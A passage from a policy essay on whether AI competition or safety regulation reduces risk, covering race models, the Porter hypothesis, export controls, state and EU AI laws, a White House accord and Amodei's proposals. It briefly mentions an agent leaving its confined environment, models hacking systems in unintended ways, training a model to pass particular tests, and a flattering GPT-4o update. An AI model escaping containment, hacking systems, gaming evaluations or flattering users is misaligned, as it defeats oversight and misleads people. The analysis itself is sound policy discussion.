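Developers that meet a safety floor can still compete on price, even if the cost of compliance keeps some entrants out. Open-weight models are the difficult case, because nobody can currently enforce safeguards on a model that people have downloaded. A floor that required lasting safeguards could exclude the most capable open models, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open. A sole licence holder would still benefit from cheaper hardware but would have little reason to pass the savings on to customers. A regulator could cap its prices, as governments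 do for some water and electricity companies.

Trying several approaches can make AI safer if developers find out which ones fail before deploying them. Suppose three developers try different ways of keeping a powerful AI under control, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of working. If they can test the methods safely and share the best, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that they will have one that works. But if each developer deploys its own method untested, and one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding one is 12.5 per cent, because all three methods must work.

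A minimum standard that requires testing before deployment can preserve the benefit of variety, as long as it doesn't force every developer to use the same method. A single developer could also seek variety by funding several teams, but the same managers would decide which ideas to pursue. Having many companies doesn't guarantee variety either, because developers that train similar models in similar ways may all overlook the same fault.

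### Decisive power

Competition may also prevent one company or state from gaining decisive power. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, describe a camp that considers concentrated control of AI the greatest danger. If a few companies controlled the technology, they would decide who could use it and on what terms, and a failure at one would disrupt everything built on its models. If only their own staff understood the models, regulators would have to rely on the companies they regulate.

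A single licence would also give great power to the government that granted it. When US officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June, customers could still buy models from OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic had been the sole developer, they would have had no domestic alternative. But competition can also help a government get what it wants, as when the Pentagon turned to OpenAI after a dispute with Anthropic.

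Competitors can check the leader's power only if they stay close behind. Epoch AI estimates that the four-month lag of open models equals about 8 points on its index. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, a four-month lag would equal about 16 points. If only the leader could automate its research, the gap might keep growing. Competition would then have determined who gained decisive power without preventing anyone from gaining it.

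Supporters of a single developer can reply that several careless companies may be worse than one careful one. Suppose three competing developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one licensed developer has a 2 per cent chance. The total risk with competition is then about 14 per cent. Suppose also that permanent domination by the licence holder would be as bad as a catastrophe, and that competition would rule it out. The single developer is then the better choice if the chance of domination is below about 12.5 per cent. That threshold should be higher for someone who thinks competition would also probably end with one dominant company.

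The comparison assumes that the licensed developer would be careful. In the race models, having no race to win gives a developer a strong reason to slow down, but outsiders would still bear much of the harm from its mistakes. There would be no domestic rival to compare its safety record with, and researchers who objected to its practices could not move to another American frontier developer. If its risk were 15 per cent instead of 2, it would be more dangerous than the three competitors together.

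Asawa and Gonzalez propose public-interest institutions that would have secure access to frontier models and train independent experts, without publishing the models' weights. Governments, companies and philanthropists would fund the institutions, which could advise regulators however many companies develop frontier AI. They would make a sole developer easier to oversee. But if that developer or its government cut someone off, the institutions could not replace the service unless they could also run frontier models for the public.

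## Do constraints drive innovation?

A safety rule may slow innovation by weakening competition, but it may also give companies a new problem to solve. Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued in 1991 that strict environmental regulation often makes companies more competitive. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis and have tested it mostly on pollution rules. Pollution is an externality, like the hazard from an AI developer's speed.

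### The weak and strong forms

Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, distinguish several versions of the claim. In the weak form, well-designed regulation prompts companies to innovate. In the strong form, the innovation often saves companies more than the regulation costs them. In the narrow form, flexible rules prompt more innovation than rules that prescribe a method.

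Porter and Claas van der Linde reasoned that pollution is often wasted material or fuel, so a company that has to reduce pollution may find savings it had overlooked. Regulation also makes investment in cleaner technology more certain to be worthwhile and stops rivals from gaining an advantage by not investing.

Critics asked why a company would need a law to make it do something profitable. One answer is that managers put off projects that cost money now and pay off later. Another is that even companies that never miss a profitable opportunity can gain from improvements their rivals are required to develop. Suppose each of two companies could spend 10 to develop a different improvement that would save it 7 and, once copied, save its rival 7 as well. Neither will spend 10 to save 7. If a rule makes both develop their improvements, each spends 10 and saves 14. Both gain because the rule also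 binds the other company, as with the common rule in the race models.

Most studies support the weak form. One early study reviewed by Ambec and colleagues found that a 1 per cent rise in the cost of controlling pollution was associated with a 0.15 per cent rise in research spending, but with no significant change in the total number of patents. Studies that count only environmental patents, however, find an increase. Regulation may therefore redirect inventors towards the regulated problem without making them more inventive overall. Such a shift would still be useful to a government that wanted more safety research.

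The strong form has much less support. Ambec and colleagues describe a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, in which stricter rules led to more environmental innovation and the innovation improved business results. But the direct cost of the rules was larger than this gain. Timing may explain some of the negative findings, since inventions take years to pay off. In 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year, but gains by the fourth year more than made up for the loss.

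Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was that environmental regulation had no statistically significant effect on productivity or competitiveness, although positive effects were more common for regions and countries than for single companies or industries. A country can gain even if some of its companies lose, for instance when better companies replace them.

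Reviews disagree about the narrow form of the Porter hypothesis, which concerns flexible rules. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis*, examined 84 highly cited papers and found that researchers confirmed the weak form most often and rejected the strong and narrow forms much more often. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, a meta-analysis of 58 papers, found support for the narrow form and a positive overall effect on green innovation.

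### The catalytic converter

The US limits on car exhaust show how a rule can force invention. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that by the late 1950s an inventor named Houdry had built a rudimentary catalytic converter, which turns harmful exhaust gases into harmless ones. Carmakers did not install it. The government later accused them of conspiring for years to keep such technology off the market, and the case ended in a settlement.

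Dexter (1979), in *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, reports that the lead in petrol ruined the catalysts, which was a real technical obstacle, but he also shows how quickly the carmakers could act when others threatened to supply the equipment. Under a 1963 law, California could require exhaust controls once it had certified that practical, affordable devices existed. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could not fit any before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could equip the 1966 models with their own controls, which were mostly engine adjustments and did not include converters.

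The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in car emissions, which no car on sale could achieve. Regulators call setting a standard beyond existing technology "technology forcing". The table, based on figures in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007), shows how far the government retreated from the original deadlines.

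| Pollutant | Original limit (grams per mile) | Original deadline | Later deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981, at a weaker limit of 1.0 |

By early 1972, five manufacturers had applied for more time to meet the 1975 emission limits. At the hearings that spring, they said the technology was not ready for mass production. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, replied that its converter had met the limits for 25,000 miles on the road and would probably last the required 50,000. Ford objected that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that drivers would not be able to buy in 1975. The regulator had to judge between companies that knew more than it did and had opposing interests in the decision.

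The government set weaker interim limits for 1975, but even these led manufacturers to put converters on most new cars. The first converters treated only hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. A three-way converter could also treat nitrogen oxides, but it worked efficiently only if the engine mixed about 14.5 parts of air with one part of fuel. Engineers added an oxygen sensor and a fuel control to keep the mixture near that ratio. Volvo introduced the system in California in late 1976 and met the original limits for all three pollutants. Cars with this system also kept more of their fuel economy and performance than cars with most other emission controls.

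Ford and General Motors had invested heavily in converters, but catalyst manufacturers and other outside firms developed the core technology. A General Motors vice-president was still calling the three-way system "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975. Volvo and its Swedish rival Saab adopted the system because rising labour costs and a stronger krona were hurting their American sales, and they hoped better technology would protect them. Dexter thinks that without foreign competitors, perhaps nobody would have shown that the system could be mass-produced, and the government might have weakened the limits further.

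The converter is therefore good evidence for combining competition with a strict minimum standard. The rule created a market for cleaner cars, and competition gave some companies a reason to meet the standard when the largest ones said they could not. But drivers waited five or six years longer for those cars than Congress had intended. A delay that long would matter more in AI, where Amodei worries about dangers six to twelve months away.

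### Chinese developers and scarce chips

The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, giving Chinese developers a strong reason to use their chips efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which were made for China and have slower connections between chips. Its technical report describes several ways it made training more efficient. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory, and set aside part of each chip to manage communication so that calculations could continue during slow transfers. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

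The communication method was a direct response to the H800's slow connections. The other efficiency techniques would also have been useful to a company with plenty of chips, and researchers at Google had helped develop one of them, using only part of a model at a time, long before the export limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He described the limits as an obstacle and did not credit them with the company's success.

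Other Chinese developers also emphasise design. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. Moonshot attributed the performance of its Kimi K3 model to changes in architecture. But American developers have also become more efficient, without any chip embargo, as the low cost of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests. Chinese developers would probably have made their efficiency gains without a chip shortage, though perhaps more slowly.

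Until recently, Chinese developers could also get round part of the shortage by renting advanced chips in overseas data centres and, according to American companies, by distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, and attributed them to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, among others. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation.

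Both routes are now more restricted. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres abroad to get licences before supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Z.AI had planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, that month. People familiar with the company told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had contributed to its delay, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, but it expects to need a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

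Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explained the difference between the two constraints in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Blocking distillation mainly affects post-training, which refines a finished model and can produce quick updates. Computing limits affect pretraining, the much larger run that gives a new model its basic abilities. Clever design reduces the number of chips a run needs, but a company with too few will still have to wait or build a smaller model.

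Scarcity has also led developers to seek other sources of chips and computing power. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to build systems around its chips. A technology researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* expects the pressure to speed up adoption of domestic chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that it would become clear in 2027 whether these chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

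None of these responses makes a model safer. If a developer learns to get twice as much capability from each chip, it can build a more dangerous model with the chips it already has. DeepSeek published its methods, so rivals with far more chips could use them too.

### Safety research that improved the product

Safety research has sometimes produced a better product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on human feedback, partly because people cannot write an exact formula for what they want. A person compares pairs of the AI's attempts at a task, a second model learns to predict which attempts people will prefer, and the AI learns to produce attempts that the second model scores highly.

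OpenAI applied the method to its GPT-3 language model and published the results in 2022. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks that required using only a supplied text, the models trained this way invented information about half as often as GPT-3. They did worse on some standard language tests, though OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing GPT-3's original training text into the training.

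No regulation required this work, so it supports only part of Porter's argument. A company that tries to make its model follow instructions may find that customers like the result, just as a factory that reduces pollution may save fuel. But companies have a reason to do such work even without rules, so a safety floor matters more for precautions that customers do not notice.

Human feedback also made AI more commercially attractive. OpenAI used it in ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 drew more money and companies into the race. Training on people's preferences can also create new faults, because people like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

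### When rules reduce innovation

Some regulation has apparently prevented useful products from reaching the market. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricted how companies could use personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps offered in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. More than a third of available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 per cent.

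Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so higher costs can stop a future success as easily as a failure. The number of new apps that soon reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps, so the loss was not limited to apps that nobody wanted. Using a model of the app market, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32 per cent, not counting the value of better privacy.

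Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and had overlooked Google's large purge of old and low-quality apps. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple's App Store, which faced the same law, had no comparable collapse, shrinking by about 8 per cent before the law and 10 per cent afterwards.

This criticism weakens the estimate for removed apps more than the estimate for new apps, because purging old apps does not directly stop developers from launching others. But Google had also changed its reviews and search results, which could have discouraged some launches. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had left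 the business, so it probably understates the effect. The law very likely reduced innovation in apps, but by an unknown amount.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, is a better-designed study of French labour law. Once a French company has 50 employees, it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The study followed 182,347 companies that started with between 10 and 100 employees, using data from 1994 to 2007. Larger companies were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share with patents dropped sharply just below the 50-employee threshold.

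Companies near the threshold might have differed in other ways, so the economists also examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their exports grew. Exporters usually patented more, but those with 45 to 49 employees did not, apparently to avoid growing past 50. Using a model to extend these results to the whole economy, the economists estimated that the law acts like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduces innovation by 5.7 per cent. The loss was confined to incremental patents. A company that expects a major invention to take it far beyond 50 employees has less reason to worry about the threshold.

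The French rules made it more expensive for companies to grow, so they grew less. The rules did not require companies to solve a technical problem, so there was little to invent in response. An AI law that applied only above a certain size could similarly discourage developers just below the threshold from growing, even if it prompted those above it to do more safety research.

### Which constraints lead to useful inventions

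Rules give inventors the most freedom when they require a result and leave the method open, as the exhaust limits did. Carmakers could meet the limits with any device, and outside suppliers could profit by finding one first. But a regulator must be able to measure the result. Exhaust tests measure grams of carbon monoxide, but nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe so directly. An AI regulator could set targets for narrower results, such as how often a model resists jailbreaks or how quickly its developer detects an agent leaving its confined environment. Developers would then have reason to improve those results, but less reason to work on dangers the tests leave out.

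Rules that require a particular method can also prompt invention, but mainly within that method. American rules on sulphur dioxide from power stations in effect required scrubbers, which remove the gas from smoke. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, did more to stimulate inventions for controlling the gas than public research spending did. According to Ambec and colleagues, when the government replaced the requirement with tradable pollution permits in 1990, companies could also save money by burning cleaner coal or blending fuels, and they had a new reason to improve the scrubbers they already owned.

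A rule that requires a certain result gives a company no reason to do better once it has complied. A charge on each unit of pollution gives it a reason to keep cutting emissions, because it saves money on every further reduction that costs less than the charge. Sweden introduced such a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1992, and 114 combustion plants made large reductions at little or no cost as they learned and improved their technology. Liability for harm could have a similar effect in AI, although a company cannot pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed its assets.

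When an input is scarce, companies find ways to use less of it. A cap on computing power would encourage AI developers to look for ways to get more capability from each chip. If better algorithms tripled the capability per chip every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of nine times as much computing power after two years. The regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to maintain the same limit on capability.

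A ban encourages substitutes if people still need what the banned product did. When governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, manufacturers developed replacements because customers still wanted refrigerators. Some replacements spared the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases. A moratorium on frontier models would also leave demand for AI in place. Developers could respond by giving permitted models better tools, letting them reason for longer or combining many of them, and the resulting systems might be as dangerous as the models the moratorium stopped.

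## What can a safety floor achieve, and when does it fail?

If only one developer adds three months of testing, its rivals gain three months on it. A law that requires the extra testing of every developer delays them all equally, so none loses its place. A safety floor can therefore remove the main commercial argument against caution, provided that each company believes the others are complying.

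In the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B, a company gained 1 by racing, whatever its rival did. A penalty of more than 1 therefore makes caution the better choice, and both companies earn 3 without paying the penalty. But if regulators catch only a quarter of violations, a company that races pays a quarter of the penalty on average. The penalty would then have to be above 4, which is more than the company could earn by racing.

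Voluntary promises carry no such penalty. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the White House accord but argued that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

A legal floor solves this problem only for the precautions it covers. Companies can go on competing over everything else, including speed.

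### More safety spending and a faster race

In the main version of Gan's model, three racing developers each spend 5 per cent of their compute on safety research. Gan also calculated the effect of a rule making all three spend more. The last column of the table adds a common rule on speed, set at the pace that would maximise the developers' joint profits.

| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability research in a race | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe with a common rule on speed |
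|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent makes safety researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of their learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns. What they learn makes each new model less dangerous, so a month of delay prevents less harm and developers have less reason to delay. They put all their remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers.

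In a similar calculation, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if nobody changed pace, but only to 66 per cent once developers respond by racing faster. In the cases Gan tried, the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

The spending rule still lowers the risk by 21 percentage points, a large effect for any law. A common rule on speed lowers it by 69 points with no extra safety spending. Gan probably exaggerates how much developers would speed up, because companies in the model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff and so lose nothing by cutting them off. A developer with shareholders would be slower to give up its revenue.

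### A weak rule on the wrong company

A safety floor can even make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. The developer adds some safety, and the specialist then adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

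In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each company adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The final level is 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, which is below the 0.5 that products already reach. The developer knows that the specialist must now reach 0.4 even if the original model has no safety work in it, so it stops paying for any. The specialist does all the safety work and stops at 0.4. Safety falls by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4, and the developer's profit rises.

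The table gives the results of several rules, calculated from Laufer and colleagues' formulas with an equal split throughout.

| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
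| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule on the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer takes all the profit. Suitable rules on both companies double safety, and both earn more than they would with no rule.

The two companies could not reach that result through an informal agreement. Once the developer had added 0.5, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.13 instead of 0.19. The developer would foresee this and refuse. The law makes each company's promise believable to the other, so companies have a legitimate commercial reason to ask for regulation.

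Laufer and colleagues proved that in this simple version, some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes most of the revenue. In a more complex example, with three specialists and with performance included as well as safety, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. Adding a floor for the developer removed the problem.

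This is an argument against regulating only the uses of AI and not the underlying models. It is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because in the economic model customers pay for all the safety they get, the developer has no rivals and the regulator can measure safety perfectly. But for the gravest dangers, regulating specialists would be a poor substitute for regulating the underlying model, because a company that sells screening software to hospitals cannot do much about a general model that also helps people make weapons.

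### When a floor is too high

Some precautions aren't worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models companies that race for a large prize and copy whichever strategy earns more. A company that ignores safety moves faster, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its winnings.

Suppose an unsafe company is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a probability *p* of a setback that loses it any winnings. If two safe companies race, each can expect half the prize. Two unsafe companies also get half each, but they finish 1.5 times as quickly and keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*. The unsafe pair is better off than the safe pair when 1.5(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which happens when *p* is below about 33 per cent.

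Each company, however, compares its own prospects against both kinds of rival. A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of 0.5. An unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, a total of 1.5. Multiplying this by 1.5 for speed and by (1 − *p*) for the risk of a setback gives 1.5 × 1.5 × (1 − *p*), which is larger than 0.5 as long as the risk is below 78 per cent.

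Between 33 and 78 per cent, companies therefore cut corners although they would all do better if none did. A floor helps in this range, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone. Above 78 per cent, companies are careful even without a floor. Below 33 per cent, in what they call the innovation zone, a floor delays useful technology for too little benefit. These boundaries apply when the prize is close. When it is far off, companies care more about their earnings along the way, and in some cases they take less risk than would be best.

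The innovation zone would be much smaller if the model counted harm to the public. Han and colleagues found the same zones when the racing companies shared the damage from a setback, but they did not add a large loss to people outside the race. If outsiders' loss from each setback were ten times what the company stood to win, racing would be worthwhile overall only at a risk below about 3 per cent. A regulator could still make the rules for ordinary chatbot errors too strict, but that danger is far smaller with rules for catastrophes.

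A regulator rarely knows which zone it is in, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) looks for incentives that would do less damage if the regulator guessed wrong. In its model, a safe company can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, for instance by refusing to work with it, or reward a safe one by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Either choice also slows the company that makes it. Severe enough punishment makes safety prevail throughout the dilemma zone but can also suppress worthwhile risks in the innovation zone. Rewards avoid that problem but may create another for frontier AI, because they help careful companies go faster, and in Gan's model speed is dangerous even when the company is careful.

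*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models companies choosing whether to make a binding promise to act safely. Most of those willing to promise act safely only if their rival promises too. A company that breaks its promise faces punishment from its rival or an outside institution. One that refuses to promise can race without punishment, but its rival will usually race as well. In the dilemma zone, this arrangement produced more safety than punishment alone, and in the innovation zone it left companies free to take risks.

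The punishment is essential because without it, a company could sign, wait for the others to slow down and then overtake them. The freedom to refuse is harder to defend for frontier AI because much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

### Five kinds of floor

"Minimum standard" can mean several things, and a developer can satisfy some of them without becoming much safer.

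| Kind of floor | What a developer must do | Example | How a developer could comply and remain dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and report accidents | California's SB 53 | Publish a weak plan and follow it |
| Process | Carry out assessments, controls and audits | European duties for general-purpose models | Check carefully for the wrong dangers |
| Tested results | Show that a model meets a set standard | Amodei's proposed capability thresholds | Train the model to pass those particular tests |
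| Safety spending | Devote a set share of resources to safety | The 25 per cent share in Gan's model | Relabel ordinary research as safety work |
| Speed | Wait before taking the next step | Amodei's proposed waiting period | Wait without making the model any safer |

Most existing laws require disclosure and set procedures. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These are companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and earn more than $500 million a year. Each company largely decides how demanding its framework is.

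*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends this approach as a way to collect evidence. The companies have most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions, requires them to disclose what they are doing and allows public bodies to check their claims. The report also says California needs better outside assessment, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement.

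New York and Illinois have followed California in enacting laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

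The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, reduce any risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can order a model off the European market. The law leaves developers much freedom in how they test and does not limit how fast they develop.

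The American federal government has no comparable law as of December 2026, although a June executive order on early access to new models has worked somewhat like licensing. Zvi lists three bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security), but they concern China's access to chips and would not set a safety floor for American developers. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a tight restriction, a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence.

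Congress is also debating pre-emption, or whether federal law should stop states from making their own AI rules. Amodei wants any federal law to be primarily a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress instead passed a weak standard and barred states from setting stricter ones, a law described as a safety floor could reduce the protection people in California or New York already have.

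### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a process floor without legal force. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company promises four layers of control:

- It monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
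- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees repairs.

The clause on hacking comes closest to requiring a result, and it addresses the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face break-in. If companies keep the whole promise, a fault will go uncorrected only if several people with different interests miss it.

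But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company can choose its own evaluator and need not publish the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, and accepted that turning the promises into law might make sense.

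Gan argues that even a legally binding version of the accord would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much by going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work, much as higher safety spending does in the model. Gan did not estimate how well the monitoring would work. If auditors told rivals how far each company had progressed, they might also make the kind of mutual pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe easier to sustain, but the accord does not require auditors to share that information.

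### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws. By June, Amodei considered them insufficient, citing the disruption that Claude Mythos Preview had caused in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In November Amodei proposed five principles for a law covering frontier developers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative site, sets them out in detail:

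1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. They disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, test and audit the models. If a risk is unacceptable, the government can block a model's release or stop the company from training or using it.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who may work for the government or for a licensed private body.
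4. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer waits before using it to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it.
5. An agency decides how much safety and security each level of capability requires. It blocks models that lack these protections, even if they pose no immediate danger.

The plan combines disclosure, process, tested results and speed. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, which avoids a fixed cap gradually allowing more capable models as algorithms improve.

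Suppose a company's next model requires 180 days of research at today's pace, and a newly trained model could double that pace. If the company used the new model immediately, the work would take 90 days. If it had to wait 60 days first, the work would take 120 days, because the company would spend those 60 days working at the old speed. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the wait would lengthen the work from 18 days to 72. The rule therefore slows development only a little while people still do most of the research, and much more once AI does most of it. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

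Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day wait, which would lengthen the work in the same example from 90 days to 97, or from 18 to 31. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to help find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments and has not made them permanent commitments. Anthropic would find longer delays easier to accept if its rivals had to delay too.

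Hot Air objects that the proposed speed limit would bind only American companies while Chinese developers continued. Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts think it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Both objections could hold even if the limit slowed the companies it covered. The critics disagree partly about whether the main danger is losing a race to China or reaching the end of the race at all.

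### What makes a floor bind

A rule changes a company's behaviour only if breaking it is likely to cost more than it saves. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company with $30 billion in annual revenue, a level Anthropic has already reached, takes in that much in under 18 minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $900 million. Blocking a model could cost the developer even more in lost sales, and it could perhaps lose its lead as well.

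Liability for damage adds to these penalties. Amodei wants it to continue alongside regulation, so that a company that follows every rule but fails to take reasonable care still has to pay. Without that liability, developers would have little reason to guard against dangers the rules missed.

Someone also has to discover violations, which depends on access to the companies. Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but Zvi says that neither has given them the full access of an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. A law could specify the access and require the evaluators to keep what they learn confidential. It could also let the regulator assign the evaluators, because a company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as companies in other industries have done.

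Outside evaluators have already produced one finding that a regulator could use. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the doubling that may trigger Anthropic's own promises to delay. Published measurements like this make it harder for a company to claim that it has not reached its own threshold.

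Tests matter only if somebody must act on the results. Leading developers already test their models and invite outsiders to do so, so Zvi doubts that a duty to test would achieve much on its own. He also thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much, if it wanted to. Amodei's plan addresses part of this criticism by giving an agency the power to block a model. The agency would still need enough technical staff to recognise an evasive report, and enough political support to block a product worth billions.

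Rules also go out of date quickly. According to Hot Air, frontier models now use about 10²⁷ calculations in training, a hundred times the European threshold. Better algorithms create the opposite problem by letting developers build dangerous models with less computing power. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's proposed framework would have the government review its thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace limits on computing power with tests of capability. If Congress had to pass each revision, the rules would probably lag behind the models.

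### Can anyone measure safety well enough?

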